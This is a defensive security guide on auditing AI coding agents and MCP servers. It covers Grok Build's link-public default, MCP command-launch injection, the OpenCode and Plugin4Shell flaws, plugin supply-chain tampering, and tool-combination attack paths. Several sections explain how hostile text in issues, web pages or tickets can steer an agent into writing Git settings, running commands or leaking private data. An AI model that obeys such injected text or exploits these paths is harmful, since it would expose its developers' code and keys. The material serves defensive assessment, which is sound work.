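Grok Build is a coding agent from SpaceXSI, the company that SpaceX and xAI formed by merging. It writes apps from people's descriptions and publishes them on the web. When publishing, people can choose "Anyone with the link", "Invited Users" or "Only You". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, "Anyone with the link" was the default.

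Each app's address usually contained four random words so that outsiders couldn't guess it. But public services collect the names that computers look up on the internet, and the security company Claroc used these records to find 43,601 Grok Build addresses. It could open 35,578 of the apps, or 82%, without logging in. TechRadar gives the share as 94.7%, which must be based on a smaller total, perhaps only the apps that were still running.

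Most of the apps were harmless, such as games and calculators, and their makers may well have wanted them public. About one in ten contained sensitive or internal business information, and 2% exposed something Claroc rated high or critical. The exposed material included an intensive care briefing with patient information, a directory of more than 3,500 hospital staff, and a timesheet app with the passwords for 18 accounts in its code.

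This default was worse than making apps public, because a user who read the label carefully would have concluded that only people who received the link could open the app. The setting depended on the address staying secret, and nothing kept it secret. An assessor who sees "anyone with the link" should treat it as "anyone", especially if a stranger could do harm with the data.

Claroc notified SpaceXSI on November 8, 2026, and the company took its own exposed apps offline within two days. This protected SpaceXSI's data but not that of its customers, whom the researchers were still notifying when TechRadar published its article.

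### Whether open defaults are worth their risk

Suppliers have a reason to ship tools with open settings. A tool that refuses connections until somebody configures it generates complaints and may lose users to a rival that works at once. OpenClaw had this problem in Docker containers, where the safe loopback setting made its gateway useless. Users had to override the setting, and the project eventually changed the default.

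OpenClaw opened only the network address, which had to be open for easy adoption, since that need didn't justify leaving out the password. A gateway that listens beyond its own machine now won't start without a login, and the setup script creates the token, so staying safe takes the user very little effort.

Many MCP servers, by contrast, ship without a login. Padilla traces this to the protocol's origins. MCP's designers mainly had local servers in mind, where the operating system decides who can connect. The network version came later, and the software kits did not enforce a login. The standard command for creating a new server therefore creates a network server with no login, according to Padilla. Elasticsearch and Redis, two popular database programs, had shipped with open network access years before and needed a similar clean-up afterwards. Padilla recommends requiring OAuth unless the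 developer explicitly turns it off.

Default settings matter most if users leave them unchanged, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. The most telling example is from Grok Build. Claroc found 24 open apps belonging to its maker, SpaceXSI, some containing staff lists and confidential advertising plans, and only one that required a password. If the company that makes a product keeps the default, its customers probably will too. Censys data fits this pattern, although it covers software updates, not settings. Before a critical flaw became public in late 2024, a median of 1.9% of servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded in a month. The rate then rose to 38.4%.

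No study cited here compares the same product with an open and a closed default, so nobody can say how many exposures a better default would have prevented. OpenClaw's exposed installations also show that closed defaults have limits, because people who want to reach their agent from a phone will find a way to open up access. Roughly as Saltzer and Schroeder expected, users change a closed default when it gets in their way but keep an open one because it seldom does. "The user can change it" is therefore no defence of an unsafe setting unless the assessor has evidence that this user has changed it.

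### Checking the file-writing server

The assessor installs the file-writing server on a spare machine with no real credentials and checks its default settings without changing them. The command `ss -ltnp` lists the listening programs and their addresses on Linux, and `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` does the same on a Mac.

| What to check | How | Result for the file-writing server |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | List the listening ports, then try to connect from a second machine | Listens on 0.0.0.0; the second machine connects |
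| Login | Send a request without credentials, and again through any proxy | None; the server accepts the request |
| Account | Look up the owner of the running process | Whoever started it, so the developer on the real laptop |
| Files | Ask for a harmless test file outside the project folder | Writes anywhere the account can |
| Sharing | Watch what it sends and announces while idle | Nothing |

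Each setting might look tolerable alone, but together they let anyone on the same network write files as the developer, without sending the agent an issue report or deceiving the model. This is more serious than a flaw that can be exploited only through the agent, and the assessor should stop the server until the developer has dealt with it.

Setting the address to 127.0.0.1 keeps other machines out, but other programs on the laptop could still connect. Using no port is better, since the host application can start a local MCP server itself and exchange messages with it directly. The developer also limits the server to the project folder. The assessor then repeats the checks on the developer's laptop, because the copy there may have old settings that a clean installation doesn't.

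The inventory needs one more correction, because the server installs its newest version every time it starts. Defaults can change between versions, as OpenClaw's did several times within a few months, so results for one version may not hold for the next. The developer therefore pins the server to one version, and the assessor records that version with the results.

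## Checking plugins, connectors and the code they depend on

The developer has pinned the file-writing server to one version, so the server's own code should stay the same as when the assessor tested it. But the server also loads nine libraries written by other people, and the pin may not cover them. Plugins (packages that add features to a host application) and connectors (a common name for MCP servers that link an agent to another service) can have the same problem, and installing any of these means running someone else's code.

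A plugin can contain more than its description suggests. According to GitHub, plugins for the command-line version of its coding agent, Copilot, can include skills (written instructions for the model), MCP servers, and hooks (commands that the host application runs automatically at certain moments). Someone who installs a plugin for its instructions may also get programs that start automatically.

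Red Hat (2026), the Linux company, warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user's only decision was to install the plugin.

### Who publishes the code

On October 29, 2026, a marketplace for editor extensions offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code let the attacker log in to the machine and sent out the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. The rest of the extension looked normal.

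The marketplace was Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs. Cursor, a code editor, relies on it because Microsoft reserves its own marketplace for Microsoft products. Cursor said the tampered version was available for about 11 hours, affected at most 5,000 of its users, and was not made by Anthropic. An inventory that listed only "Anthropic" as the extension's publisher would not have helped, so the assessor should also record which marketplace or registry each copy comes from.

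A marketplace listing is weak evidence that anyone has reviewed the code. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the security company OX submitted a test server to 11 MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it. The test contained no real malware, according to the Russian magazine Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). A marketplace might have been stricter with a harmful server, so the experiment mainly shows that getting listed is easy.

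### A configuration entry is a command

Host applications usually keep their list of MCP servers in a configuration file. This is the entry for the maintenance agent's code search server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "code-search": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["/home/dev/tools/code_search.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

To start the server, the host application runs the program named after `command` with the arguments listed after `args`. It can only confirm that the program is an MCP server by starting it and waiting for a correct reply. If somebody changed `python` to `echo` and the path to `PLACEHOLDER`, the host application would run `echo`, which would print `PLACEHOLDER` and exit. The developer would see an error that the server failed to start, but the command would already have run.

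Anyone who can edit this file can therefore run programs with the developer's permissions. A reviewer should treat it as code, even though it looks like a list of settings.

Some projects include a file like this. Claude Code, for example, can read MCP servers from `.mcp.json` in the project folder. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026) reports that Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs showed how a pull request (a proposed change to a project) could add an entry to that file. If a developer had already marked the project as trusted, then switched to the proposed change and started Claude Code, the command in the new entry could run before the developer asked the agent to do anything.

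Anthropic replied that trusting a folder also covers whatever the developer later puts in it, including other branches (parallel versions) of the project. It defended its built-in browser in much the same way. But developers often fetch a pull request to decide whether it is safe, and in Breen's demonstration the command could run before they had read the changes.

The maintenance agent's project accepts changes from outside contributors, so this applies to its developer. The developer could prevent the problem by reading any changes to configuration files before switching to a contributor's branch. Opening unfamiliar branches in a container with no real credentials would limit the damage if the developer missed something.

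An approval prompt may also leave out part of the entry. Luz (2026), in *Envade*, found that when a user followed a link to install an MCP server, VS Code showed five fields in its dialog and installed five more without showing them. One of the hidden fields set environment variables, which can change what a harmless-looking program does, as ripgrep's settings file did. One click on a crafted link was enough to run an attacker's code. The assessor should read the saved entry, even if somebody approved it in a dialog.

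### The dispute over MCP's local launch method

In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP starts local servers is a "critical, systemic vulnerability". MCP's standard software kits, which developers use to build host applications and servers, include a function for starting a local server. The developer's program gives this function a command and a list of arguments. The function runs whatever command it receives, then exchanges messages with the program it started through standard input and output (STDIO), the text channels that an operating system gives every program.

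That is safe as long as someone trustworthy wrote the command. OX found products that let people add MCP servers through a web page, with code that amounted to this:

```python
def add_server(form):
    return StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

In the Python kit, `StdioServerParameters` describes a server to start. Whoever fills in the form chooses a program that will run on the product's machine with the product's privileges. Filtering out special characters would not prevent this, because the form is meant to accept a command.

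OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* goes through the affected products one by one. These five show how the mistake varied.

| Product | Who could supply the command | Status OX gives |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach it, because it gave visitors a login token automatically | All versions affected |
| LiteLLM | Users with a login | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | In effect anyone, because registration was open | Patched, according to OX's main report |
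| DocsGPT | Anyone who could send it a request | Official website patched; downloadable version 0.15.0 listed as affected |
| Upsonic | Users, from a list of permitted commands | Warning added in 0.72.0 |

DocsGPT's web page had no option for starting a local server, but the program behind the page still accepted requests to start one. Hiding an option on a page doesn't disable it, so a tester has to send the request directly. Upsonic's list of permitted commands failed because some of those commands have options that run other commands, another case of argument injection.

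The repair is to let outsiders choose a server by name only, from entries that the product's developer or administrator has written:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "code-search": StdioServerParameters(
        command="python", args=["/srv/tools/code_search.py"]),
}

def add_server(form):
    return SERVERS[form["name"]]
```

OX says that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. It also ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained ten CVEs. (Its main report gives Jaaz, one of the affected products, the same CVE number as Bisheng. The advisory gives Jaaz CVE-2026-30616, so readers should search for that number.)

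Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour expected. Its reason, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, is that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also considers the launch method a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning the input. Xakep reports that about a week after OX first contacted Anthropic, the company added a warning to its security policy that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution, a change that OX says fixed nothing.

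### Testing the two positions

OX's description of the kits is correct, and Anthropic accepts it. But OX's objection that the command runs even when no server starts, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, is weaker than it sounds. Any launcher would have this problem, because a program has to be running before the launcher can check whether it is an MCP server. The behaviour does matter to testers, because an error message doesn't mean that nothing ran.

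OX also claims that any developer who builds on the kits inherits the exposure. This is too broad, because the flaw requires that an outsider can influence the configuration entry. The maintenance agent's host application can use the same launch method without letting a stranger choose the command, since it starts its servers from the developer's own file.

The scale figures have the same weakness. Download counts include copies whose configuration outsiders can't edit, and a public MCP server may never start another server. I would treat the figures as a loose upper limit. The six platforms are much better evidence because OX ran commands on them.

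Finally, OX claims that one change to the kits would protect every project that uses them. It suggests either a list of permitted commands or "manifest-only execution", which presumably means starting only servers that a prepared file describes. OX's own research weakens the case for a list, since OX got past the ones in Upsonic and another product, Flowise. A manifest would work better, but developers who write their own servers would need to add entries to it. A product could then repeat the old mistake by letting outsiders write the manifest.

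Anthropic's argument about permission holds for someone who edits a configuration file on their own laptop. It doesn't apply to LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command and the operator approved nothing. The argument is also weaker for coding agents, because although most of those OX tested prompted the user at least once before changing the configuration, the user might not know what the change contained. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, didn't prompt the user at all, so hostile text on a web page could lead it to add and start a malicious server (CVE-2026-30615).

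The argument that developers must control the input is stronger. Only the product has the information needed to distinguish its administrator's commands from a stranger's, so a check inside the kit would be unreliable. But OX Security names 14 products with some version of the flaw, and lists five more that other researchers had reported separately. When that many teams misuse a function in the same way, its designers have good reason to make misuse harder. They could require developers to mark a command as trusted before the kit will run it. Careless developers would mark everything as trusted, but a reviewer could at least search for the marks.

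Anthropic seems right that the flaw is in the products, and OX seems right that the kits make it too easy to introduce. LangChain, whose library connects many agents to MCP servers, gave OX the same answer as Anthropic. Others replied that the command runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine's computing power for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

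An assessor can check for the problem without deciding who is to blame. For each agent, they should find every place that stores a launch command, and everyone and everything that can change it, including the agent itself if it has a tool that writes files.

### How a web address reached a shell in OpenCode

In OX's cases, somebody entered the dangerous value as a command, but in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with over 218,000 stars on GitHub, it was a web address. On October 19, 2026, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security disclosed that a remote MCP server could run code on the computer of an OpenCode user who connected to it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The flaw affected Windows, including Windows Subsystem for Linux.

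The address passed through four parts, which four different groups of people control.

| Part | What it did with the address | Who controls the part |
|---|---|---|
| Remote MCP server | Supplied it as the page where the user should log in | The server's operator, possibly an attacker |
| OpenCode | Asked a library to open it in the user's browser | Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode |
| `open`, a small library | Put it into a PowerShell command without properly escaping it | The library's maintainers |
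| PowerShell, a Windows shell | Interpreted part of it as a command | Microsoft |

A reviewer reading only OpenCode's code would have seen a harmless-looking request to open a browser, and one reading only the library might have assumed that its callers pass only addresses they trust. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to follow the address from the server to the shell. The model plays no part in that path, so a better model, or one that resists prompt injection, would not have helped.

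The flaw was in versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and Anomaly fixed it in 1.18.33 on September 28, 2026. That version checks the address's scheme, the part before the colon, such as `https`. According to Pillar, this check isn't enough, because an ordinary-looking HTTPS address can contain the hostile text. The essential change was a newer version of the library, which quotes the address correctly. Pillar advises developers to avoid the shell, as the repaired line-counting tool does.

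### The same library in earlier cases

In 2025 the security company JFrog had reported a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a program that connects to remote MCP servers. During login, a malicious server could reply with a crafted address that mcp-remote would try to open in a browser. SC Media traces the flaw to the same `open()` function and says that JFrog used it to start the Windows Calculator. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-28894 · Unknown · Mcp-Remote* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, 0.1.16 as the fix, and about 437,000 downloads.

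Other programs had the same flaw. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes finding it in Cherry Studio, a desktop application for AI models, and in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. NVD's *CVE-2025-58062 Detail* records it in openmcp-client, a VS Code extension. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* describes a related flaw in the use-mcp library, where a hostile login address could run a script in the user's browser instead of a command in a shell.

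This history gives assessors reason to check how any program that connects to remote MCP servers opens the login page, and which library and version it uses. A fix to the library removes the flaw from a program only once that program has updated its copy.

### Whether a malicious server is the user's own problem

Pillar reported the OpenCode flaw privately at the end of August. About a month later, Anomaly confirmed receiving the report but said that malicious MCP servers are "outside their threat model". It released the fix without a CVE or a security advisory.

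That view is reasonable for local servers, because they already run with the user's privileges and can do harm without a flaw in OpenCode.

Remote servers are different because someone who connects to one hasn't agreed to let its operator run programs on their computer. They accept only that the operator will see whatever the agent sends and that the server's replies may mislead the model. The makers of Cherry Studio and Gemini CLI apparently agreed, since Obsidian says they fixed the flaw promptly. An honest server can also become malicious if someone breaks into it. Anomaly's position therefore seems too narrow, and its decision to fix the flaw anyway suggests that it didn't consider the danger acceptable.

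The decision also affects vulnerability scanners, which compare installed versions with published records such as CVEs. Without a record, they would report nothing about OpenCode 1.18.32. Pillar rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, so a company's scan could come back clean while it runs software with a critical flaw.

OpenCode users had been in a similar position before. According to Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*, OpenCode used to start a local web server with no login, which let any website run code on the user's machine. That flaw did get a CVE number, CVE-2026-22812, but researcher Vladimir Panteleev said the developers patched it silently, and OpenCode didn't appear to mention the CVE anywhere.

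### What a pinned plugin promises

Most of these risks grow if the code can change after somebody has reviewed it. Marketplaces for agent plugins deal with this by pinning, which means listing each plugin with a commit hash that identifies one snapshot of its code in Git. Once somebody has reviewed that snapshot, every agent that installs the plugin should get the same code, even if the author later changes the plugin.

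In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR showed that four coding agents could install a different version of a plugin from the one that had been pinned. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw, lists Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI as affected. Each agent asked Git for the pinned snapshot but never checked that it had received it.

The check matters because whoever controls a plugin's repository, where its code is kept, also chooses the names of its Git branches. Git normally allows a branch name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and it may then pick the branch instead of the commit. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled the repository could use this to make the agent install different code while the pin still looked correct. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity with the same result. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes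 the repair as one line of code that compares the snapshot Git delivered with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR calls this a zero-click attack. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moves a pin to a newer snapshot, the agent repeats the flawed step without the user doing anything. To attack people who have already installed a plugin, the attacker has to wait for the marketplace to change the pin. This is a small obstacle, because authors update plugins often and the attacker could submit a harmless update for review.

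The attacker also needs control of the repository, which AIR's earlier research suggests is not hard to get. AIR had published a plugin that reached more than 26,000 agents, and it found 925 skills whose repositories somebody had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it says was not affected, so it benefits when people distrust other marketplaces. But the two fixes support its account of the flaw, and Codex's changelog describes the repair in almost the same terms.

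### Which agents have fixed it

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27, 2026.

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, from June 16 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | An entry about verifying plugin checkouts in the list of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No entry about checking the installed snapshot |
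| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by November 18, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so anyone who keeps it up to date has the fix. Google tells Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this kind of pinning. Those who stay on Gemini CLI will still have the flaw. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported on September 18 that nobody had assigned a CVE and that none of the four vendors had issued an advisory. Digital Matters found none either.

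GitHub defends Copilot by saying its platform doesn't allow branch names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers respond that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's documentation lists any Git address as a valid source, which confirms this. GitHub also promises there that pinned installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". That is true for plugins on GitHub, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers may allow the misleading names.

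Copilot users can therefore avoid the known attack by installing only plugins whose repositories are on GitHub. They are also less exposed than Claude Code or Codex users, because Copilot automatically updates only plugins from its built-in marketplace unless the user turns on updates for others.

### Libraries that change under a pinned server

Pinning a tool to one release can still leave the libraries it depends on free to change. James Lagermann, of the network security company Corelight, examined an MCP server that the company had pinned to one release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of libraries in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

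The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a server and starts it from one line of configuration. The server came with a lock file, which records the exact version of every library and a hash of its contents. The launcher did not use this file. Whenever it rebuilt the server, it chose from the library versions then available in the public registry. The server's own version number stayed the same.

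Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them fetched libraries from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The sample wasn't random, but the pattern is probably common, because the convenient launch commands recommended for many servers work this way.

A hijacked library may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, so a server that rebuilds every couple of days is more likely to pick it up than one updated four times a year. In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) got into MCP-related packages on PyPI, the main Python package registry, and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

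Corelight solved the problem for five servers by installing each one once from its lock file, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

But a frozen server doesn't receive fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those affected security. OpenCode's users needed the new version of a small library, and a frozen copy would have kept the old one. Lagermann's own servers are checked for vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning if any are found. A small team may not manage that, but freezing a server without assigning someone to update it only replaces one risk with the risk of missing security fixes.

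### A checklist for each plugin and server

The assessor can now go through the maintenance agent's message-sending server, which has 61 libraries, more than any of the other three.

1. Who publishes the code? Record the author, the repository and the registry or marketplace that this copy came from, and check that the author's own site links to the same place. The message-sending server comes from a single volunteer, and its repository changed hands in the spring. That isn't proof of anything wrong, but the assessor should read the changes made since then.

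2. Which version runs? Look at the installed files, because the configuration shows only which version somebody asked for. For a plugin pinned to a commit, compare the installed snapshot with the pin, and make sure that the host application has the Plugin4Shell fix. Here the installed version is 1.2.4, as the inventory says.

3. What does it depend on? List the installed libraries, start the server again after a few days and compare. The message-sending server's list has changed in six places, so the developer reinstalls it from its lock file and starts it directly. Then search the libraries for any that start a shell or open a browser, and trace what reaches them.

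4. Who can change its configuration? Find every file, web page and installation link that can add or edit a launch command, including files inside projects. The developer's own account can edit the maintenance agent's configuration, and so can every server that runs under that account. An attacker who took over one server could therefore add another, which would start along with the agent and keep running after somebody repaired the first. Moving the file to a place that the servers' account can't write to closes this route, but it requires a separate account for the servers.

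5. How would the developer notice a fix? CVE alerts are useful but would have missed both OpenCode's repair and the one in Claude Code. Subscribe to each project's releases, read its list of changes, and put a date in the calendar for checking versions even if no alert has arrived. The entry needs a person's name beside it. For the message-sending server, the developer chooses the first Monday of each month.

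## Checking what tools can do in combination

After the repairs so far, the maintenance agent's code search tool and file-writing server would each pass a review. The file-writing server can write only inside the project folder, but that folder contains Git's settings for the project, some of which specify commands for Git to run. If the agent can change those settings with one tool and run Git with another, it can run almost any command under the developer's account, although neither tool provides that ability by itself.

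### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Cyata, a startup that secures AI agents, found this problem in a widely used pair of servers. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in mcp-server-git, the Git server that Anthropic maintains as an example for other developers. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution* (2026) dates the disclosure to January 20, 2026.

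| Flaw | What the server failed to check | What that allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the agent created a new repository (a folder whose history Git records) | Git could work in any folder that the server could access | The maintainers removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether a value for Git was really an option | Argument injection that could overwrite files | The server rejects values that start with a hyphen, and checks that the value names something in the project's history |
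| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the requested repository was the one the operator had chosen | The agent could use other repositories on the machine | The server works out where both paths lead and refuses any outside the permitted one |

The third flaw was the easiest to overlook because the server had a `--repository` setting meant to restrict it to one project, and an operator who used the setting had good reason to think it worked.

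Anyone running the server needs version 2025.12.18 or later. GitLab records that the maintainers had already removed the repository-creating tool in 2025.9.25. For the other two flaws, the descriptions in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but they predate the release, and OSV's version data lists 2025.12.18. Even 2025.12.18 is only a minimum, because GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists a later path flaw in the tool that selects files for Git to record.

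### Why a file-writing server made it worse

On their own, the three flaws let an outsider who could mislead the agent overwrite files, or load private ones into the model's conversation. Running code required four conditions:

- The agent reads text that an outsider can write, and the text can steer its tool calls.
- Git treats a folder within the agent's reach as a repository.
- The settings in that folder can name commands, which Git runs during its ordinary work.
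- Some tool can write those settings.

The Git server couldn't meet the last condition, because it had no tool for writing whatever text the model chose. Anthropic's separate file server could write the settings but not run anything. Many code editors with built-in agents could also write files, so an operator might have met the condition without installing the file server.

The file-writing tools couldn't mark a file as executable, which operating systems normally require before running it as a program. This restriction didn't help because Git passes the commands in its settings to a shell, so the files involved don't need to be marked executable.

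Cyata's first report, in June 2025, covered only the two path problems, and Anthropic marked it "informative" a day later without accepting it as a vulnerability. In July, Cyata sent a second report with the argument injection and the code execution, and Anthropic reopened the case. Anthropic accepted it in September and committed a fix in December. The second report contained both a new flaw and the combination, so the timeline doesn't show which of them changed Anthropic's mind. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

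The updates fix the Git server's own bugs, but Git still follows the settings of the repository that the operator has permitted. If a file-writing tool can change those settings, all four conditions can still hold even though neither server has a bug. Cyata therefore advises operators to check which servers run together as well as updating the Git server. Some editors have since restricted what their agents can write, which may protect their users.

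*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case, reported by Snyk Labs, in which an attack needed two servers. One server fetched web pages and the other converted files to plain text. Hidden instructions on a page could lead the agent to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out with the first. Each call looked valid on its own, so someone checking the log one line at a time might see nothing wrong.

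### Why testing every order doesn't scale

A thorough tester might try the tools in every possible sequence. With four tools, each used at most once, there are 4 sequences of one call, 4 × 3 = 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four. A patient person could test all 64 in a day or two.

An agent with ten tools can call one or more of them in 9,864,100 different sequences, even if it uses each tool at most once. At one minute per test, trying every sequence once would take almost 19 years. The real number is higher because an agent can call the same tool several times, with different arguments each time. The model may also choose differently the next time it gets the same request.

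Ignoring the order in which an agent uses its tools would leave fewer cases to check, since ten tools form only 1,023 groups. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that securing an agent means considering all such combinations. But the order often determines whether a combination is dangerous. For example, changing Git's settings has no effect until Git next runs.

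Checking pairs takes much less work. For each pair, the assessor asks whether the first tool can change something that the second one reads or runs, then checks the reverse. Ten tools need only 90 checks. *X-AgentRed* (2026) uses the same shortcut in a system that tests agents by attacking them. The system links one tool to another if the first tool's effect can meet a condition the second needs, then follows the links to build longer sequences.

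### Labels and links

The assessor first labels each tool by what a call to it can do. Snyk Labs uses three labels, for tools that bring in untrusted content, read private data or send information out. In its example, an agent could read tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system, and anyone could submit a ticket. The agent could also open local files and make web requests, so a stranger's ticket could lead it to leak a password.

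Those three labels work well for finding data leaks. They would miss the Git case, where the harm comes from running a command, so an assessor of a coding agent needs five:

1. Takes in untrusted text
2. Reads secrets
3. Writes files
4. Runs code
5. Sends data out

A tool that runs any code the caller chooses should also get the other four labels, unless a sandbox prevents it, because the code can do whatever the account it runs under can do.

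The assessor should take the labels from the tool's code and settings, since its description may leave something out. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found descriptions and code disagreeing in 10% to 13% of cases. The paper's system, also called ACaM, derives the labels of Python agents from the code. It uses a language model only for questions that ordinary code analysis can't settle, such as whether a check is meant to control access. If it can't analyse part of a tool, it marks that part "unknown" instead of safe. An assessor working by hand should do the same, and treat "unknown" as "yes" when looking for dangerous paths.

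The next step is to draw the links, or edges. Some run through the model. Untrusted text that a tool returns can influence every later call, and secrets that a tool returns can end up in the arguments of any later call.

Other links bypass the model, and these are easier to miss. Santra and colleagues describe three tools that each look harmless. The first reads a password for an online service and stores it in memory that the tools share. The second writes the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to a debugging service. The debugging service receives a password it never needed, and the password may never pass through the model. To find such links, the assessor should list every file, database and area of shared memory that more than one tool uses.

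Finally, the assessor looks for paths that start with untrusted text and end in harm. It is usually quicker to trace these paths backward from the harm, as when tracing a value through code.

### The maintenance agent's graph

The assessor reads the code of the maintenance agent's Git server, which isn't Anthropic's, and finds that the server accepts any repository path the model sends, so it can read the developer's private projects. The message-sending tool lets the model choose the channel, and the team shares one channel with outside contributors.

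| Part | Takes in untrusted text | Reads secrets | Writes files | Runs code | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host application | Issue reports | No | No | No | No |
| Code search | Contributors' code and comments | No, the project is public | No | No, since the repair | No |
| Git | Contributors' notes | Private projects | Yes, when it switches versions | Commands in Git's settings | Uploads to the code-hosting site |
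| File writing | No | No | Anywhere in the project folder | No | No |
| Message sending | No | No | No | No | Any chat channel |

The labels describe what the model can make each tool do. Someone who took over a server completely could do more, because the servers still share the developer's account.

The host application, code search and Git all pass outside text to the model, which can then call any of the four tools. The file-writing tool has direct links to code search and Git because it can change what they read, including Git's settings. Git is linked to code search because using Git to switch to another version of the project replaces the files that code search reads.

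One more link leads outside the agent to the developer, who runs the project and uses Git in the same folder. Leaving people out of the graph would hide two of the five dangerous paths. Each begins with outside text reaching the model.

| Path | Tools and people involved | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File writing, then Git | A command in Git's settings runs under the developer's account, which can read the cloud key |
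| 2 | Git, used twice | The agent reads a private project and publishes part of it in the public one |
| 3 | Git, then message sending | The agent posts private code in the channel shared with outsiders |
| 4 | Git, then the developer | The agent switches the folder to a stranger's version of the project, and the developer runs it |
| 5 | File writing, then the developer | The agent leaves harmful code or Git settings in the folder, and the developer runs them |

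The assessor then goes through the possible removals one at a time and counts the paths that each would cut.

| What the developer removes | Paths cut |
|---|---|
| The Git tool | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| The file-writing tool | 1 and 5 |
| The Git server's access to other projects | 2 and 3 |
| The message-sending tool | 3 |
| The code search tool | None |
| Public issue reports | None |

Removing the Git tool cuts four of the five paths. The agent could still search the code and write a fix, and the developer would commit and push the changes by hand. Somebody has to check each fix before publishing it anyway, so this adds less work than it might seem.

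Blocking public issue reports would not fully close any attack path, because outside text also arrives in code, comments and notes. It would still make an attack harder, since a stranger could no longer start the agent by filing a report.

The number of paths doesn't measure how serious they are. Path 1 needs no action from the developer and leads to the cloud key, so it would deserve attention even if it were the only path. A developer who wants to keep the Git tool can block this path by stopping the file-writing tool from changing Git's settings.

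Because of path 5, the same restriction is needed even if the Git tool is removed. Git's usual list of changes doesn't include its own settings, so even a careful developer who reads the agent's changes before running them could approve the fix and then run the stranger's command just by using Git.

### How often real tools combine dangerously

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, applied something close to Snyk's three labels to 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. A language model suggested labels from the tools' descriptions, and three reviewers checked them. The researchers then ran the tools and confirmed at least one dangerous capability in 1,062 of them. Of these, 487 brought in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 sent data out.

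Those tools came from 370 servers, only two of which had all three capabilities. A reviewer looking for a single server that could read a stranger's instructions, find a secret and send it away would have approved nearly all of them.

To test whether separate tools could leak data together, the researchers built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They put hostile instructions where the first tool would read them and ran each chain ten times with approval prompts off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The chain that never leaked joined tools for reading web pages, looking up work plans and naming music collections, which the model had little reason to use together.

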